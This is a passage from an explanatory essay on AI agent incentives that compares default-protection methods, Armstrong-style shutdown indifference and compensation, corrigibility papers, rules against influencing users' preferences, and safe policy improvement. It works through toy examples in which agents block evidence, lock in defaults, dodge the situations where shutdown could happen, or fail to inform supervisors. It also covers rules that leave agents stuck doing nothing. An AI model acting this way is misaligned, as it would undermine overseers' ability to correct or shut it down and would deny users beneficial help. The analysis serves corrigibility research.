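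To protect the default in the two-period example, designers would have the agent evaluate every early act as though its later default will be X, the default it would have if it did nothing in period 1. Waiting is then worth 5 and paying the fee to switch to Y is worth 4.5, so the agent waits. Its models disagree after the signal, and it ends up with 5 instead of 5.5.

The method needs an estimate of what the default would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one: simulating a policy that designers trust, writing a rule for how the protected state usually changes, or freezing that state at its present value. All three give X in this example. If X were a contract that would expire before period 2, freezing the state would give the wrong answer.

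### What remains when the path is gone

Removing the path through the default leaves other paths in place. The modified agent can still get 6 by blocking the signal, and it would give up any amount below 1 to block it. The original agent would give up at most 0.5, so removing the early switch doubles the value of avoiding evidence.

The agent could also make Y irreversible, and doing so would still be worth up to 1 if designers protected only the default. Designers would have to identify this path and any others that lead to the same result. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of drawing the right diagram among the main obstacles to using their method.

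An agent that ignores its effect on the default also loses a reason to be careful. In the earlier water supply example, a sophisticated inertial agent kept using the river because it knew it might get stuck with the well. An agent with a path-specific objective would assume the river will still be its default next month, so it would switch to the well and get stuck there, as the naive agent did.

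Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method is safe only if the protected part of the world is stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to damage it. In their simulated recommender system, users became more interested in whatever they saw. Protecting users' preferences made their tastes change more slowly with little loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some change. A default that continues the agent's last choice is far from stable, since every switch changes it.

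### Compensating the agent for a worse default

Designers could cancel out a difference between two defaults instead of hiding it. Stuart Armstrong proposed this in 2010 for agents that might resist being switched off. As *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains, an agent that shuts down would receive the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. It would then have no reason to seek or avoid shutdown.

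In the two-period example, having Y as the default is worth 6 and having X is worth 5. If the agent receives an extra reward of 1 whenever the signal arrives while it holds X, both defaults are worth 6 to it, and it has no reason to give up reward to switch early. The extra reward changes only the agent's objective. The agent still ends up with X and gets 5 under the original rewards.

Designers could make the two defaults equal by subtracting 1 from Y instead of adding 1 to X. Both defaults would then be worth 5 when the signal arrives, but the agent could still get 6 by blocking the signal and taking Y. Adding 1 to X avoids this because the agent gets 6 with or without the signal. But the agent must receive the extra reward only if the signal arrives. If it received the reward whenever it started period 2 with X, it could get 7 by blocking the signal.

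*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a similar failure in a simple version of Armstrong's proposal. The agent is indifferent to shutdown once it reaches a situation where someone could press the button, but it may still take a different route to avoid that situation. Giving the agent as much reward as it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether removes this incentive, but it leaves the agent exactly indifferent, so nothing determines what it will do.

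An inertial agent doesn't have this problem, because when two options are equally good it keeps its default. It is also easier to compensate than an agent with a single model. Write g_p for the value of having Y as the default instead of X under model p, and C for the extra reward for holding X. With free switching, an agent that starts with X switches early only if C is less than g_p under every model, and one that starts with Y moves to X only if C is greater than g_p under every model. The agent therefore stays where it is whenever

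min g_p ≤ C ≤ max g_p.

If Y were the better default by 0.4 under one model and by 1.6 under another, any compensation from 0.4 to 1.6 would work. In the two-period example, g_p is 1 under every model, so the compensation C has to be exactly 1. With a fee of 0.5 for switching in either direction, any C from 0.5 to 1.5 would work.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) also discusses making an agent behave as if a certain event could never happen. If designers made the agent treat the signal as impossible, it would see no reason to switch early or to block the signal, but it would be wrong about its own future. It would wait, expecting to take Y for free in period 2. When the signal arrived, it would keep X and again get 5.

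Recent papers on shutdown differ on how indifferent an agent should be. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to alter any goal so that an agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement not to cause shutdown requests, because perhaps an agent should encourage people to shut it down if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

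Likewise, a fully compensated agent has no reason to tell a supervisor that X is the worse default, even if doing so would be honest and take almost no effort. Ideally, designers would remove only the agent's incentive to manipulate the supervisor, but compensation also removes its incentive to inform the supervisor.

### Requiring present and future evaluations to agree

The agent values the early switch because every model favours Y before the signal. It could instead require an act to look good after the signal as well. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for AI systems whose users change. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences that the user might come to have:

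EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

Here π is the policy, and θ is the user's state of mind, which determines how the user values outcomes. The rule resembles the inertia rule, with a person's possible preferences in place of the agent's models, but this rule always compares a policy with doing nothing, so adopting a new policy doesn't change the standard for the next one.

In the two-period example, suppose the agent may give up X for another act only if it prefers that act under every model, both before the signal and after either answer. Y is worth 6 before the signal but could be worth as little as 2.8 afterwards, so the agent rejects the early switch even if it is free. It also has no reason to block the signal, because the rule counts every evaluation the agent could have reached, and Y would fail even if the signal never arrived. The agent behaves as though its models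 already disagreed, much as White thinks they should, and it gets 5.

It would leave X only if X were worth less than 2.8. Carroll and colleagues give an example of such a clear case, in which Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's possible future selves disagree about which career is better, but they all think either is better than remaining stuck, so the AI system may encourage either one.

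Such cases may be rare. Carroll and colleagues worked out what eight objectives would lead a system to do in five other invented examples. A version of their rule that also picks an efficient policy led to inaction in four of the five, if showing ordinary news instead of clickbait counts as inaction. Another objective, which forbids any influence on the user's preferences, led to inaction in all five. Only these two objectives never produced behaviour that Carroll and colleagues judged undesirable. The results suggest that avoiding bad influence this way could mean giving up most good influence too, but five examples chosen to expose problems can't show how often a real system would end up doing nothing.

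Some of that caution may be unavoidable. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She dislikes the first nudge but is glad of it once she has more energy. The payoffs are the same as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the videos, but no rule that uses only the payoffs can distinguish the two cases. Likewise, a designer can't tell from the payoffs alone whether an agent is securing a default that people would be grateful for.

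Relying on a single evaluation avoids the paralysis. If the agent always used its evaluation from before the signal, it would wait and then take Y, as it would under a standing plan. But the first evaluation can be a poor guide. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his initial wishes would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

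### When each improvement becomes the next baseline

Safe policy improvement takes a more permissive approach to agreement. It requires every current model to favour a change but doesn't consult future evaluations. The method of Petrik and colleagues for replacing an organisation's existing policy chooses the policy π that achieves

max_π min_ξ [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)],

where π_B is the baseline policy, ξ is a model and ρ is the total expected reward. In other words, it looks for the largest improvement that it can guarantee.

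In the two-period example, the baseline policy is to keep X. Paying to switch early guarantees an improvement of 0.5, while waiting and then taking Y guarantees an improvement of 1, so under this method the agent waits. If the whole policy then becomes the new baseline, the agent follows it as a standing plan, takes Y after the signal and gets 6. If the new baseline is only the agent's current action, holding X, the agent keeps X and gets 5.

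If the true model is in the set every time the method is repeated, each policy is at least as good as the one before, so the last is at least as good as the first. But Petrik and colleagues build the set from data, and it contains the true model only with some chosen probability. If that probability were 95% in each round and the rounds were independent, the chance that the set contained the true model in all ten rounds would be only about 60%.

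The order of improvements can also determine where the process stops. Suppose the baseline is worth exactly 5, policy P is worth between 5.5 and 6.5, and policy Q is worth between 5.4 and 12.6. Both policies are certain improvements, but the method chooses P because it guarantees slightly more. After P has run for a while, its value is known from the records to be 6. P is now the baseline and Q could be worse, so the method stays with P, although Q may be worth twice as much. If P had never been an option, the method would have adopted Q.

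Data collection reinforces this effect. Petrik and colleagues note that organisations usually collect data while running their baseline policy, so they know much more about it than about the alternatives. In their error bound, the uncertainty about an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times someone has tried it. A hundred times as many records reduce the error to a tenth, but records of P may not reduce the error for Q at all.

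Petrik and colleagues designed their method for a single improvement, and its calculation gives no value to becoming the next baseline. An agent that used it repeatedly would have no reason to choose P in order to block Q, but it would still block Q, and the calculation would not count this as a loss.
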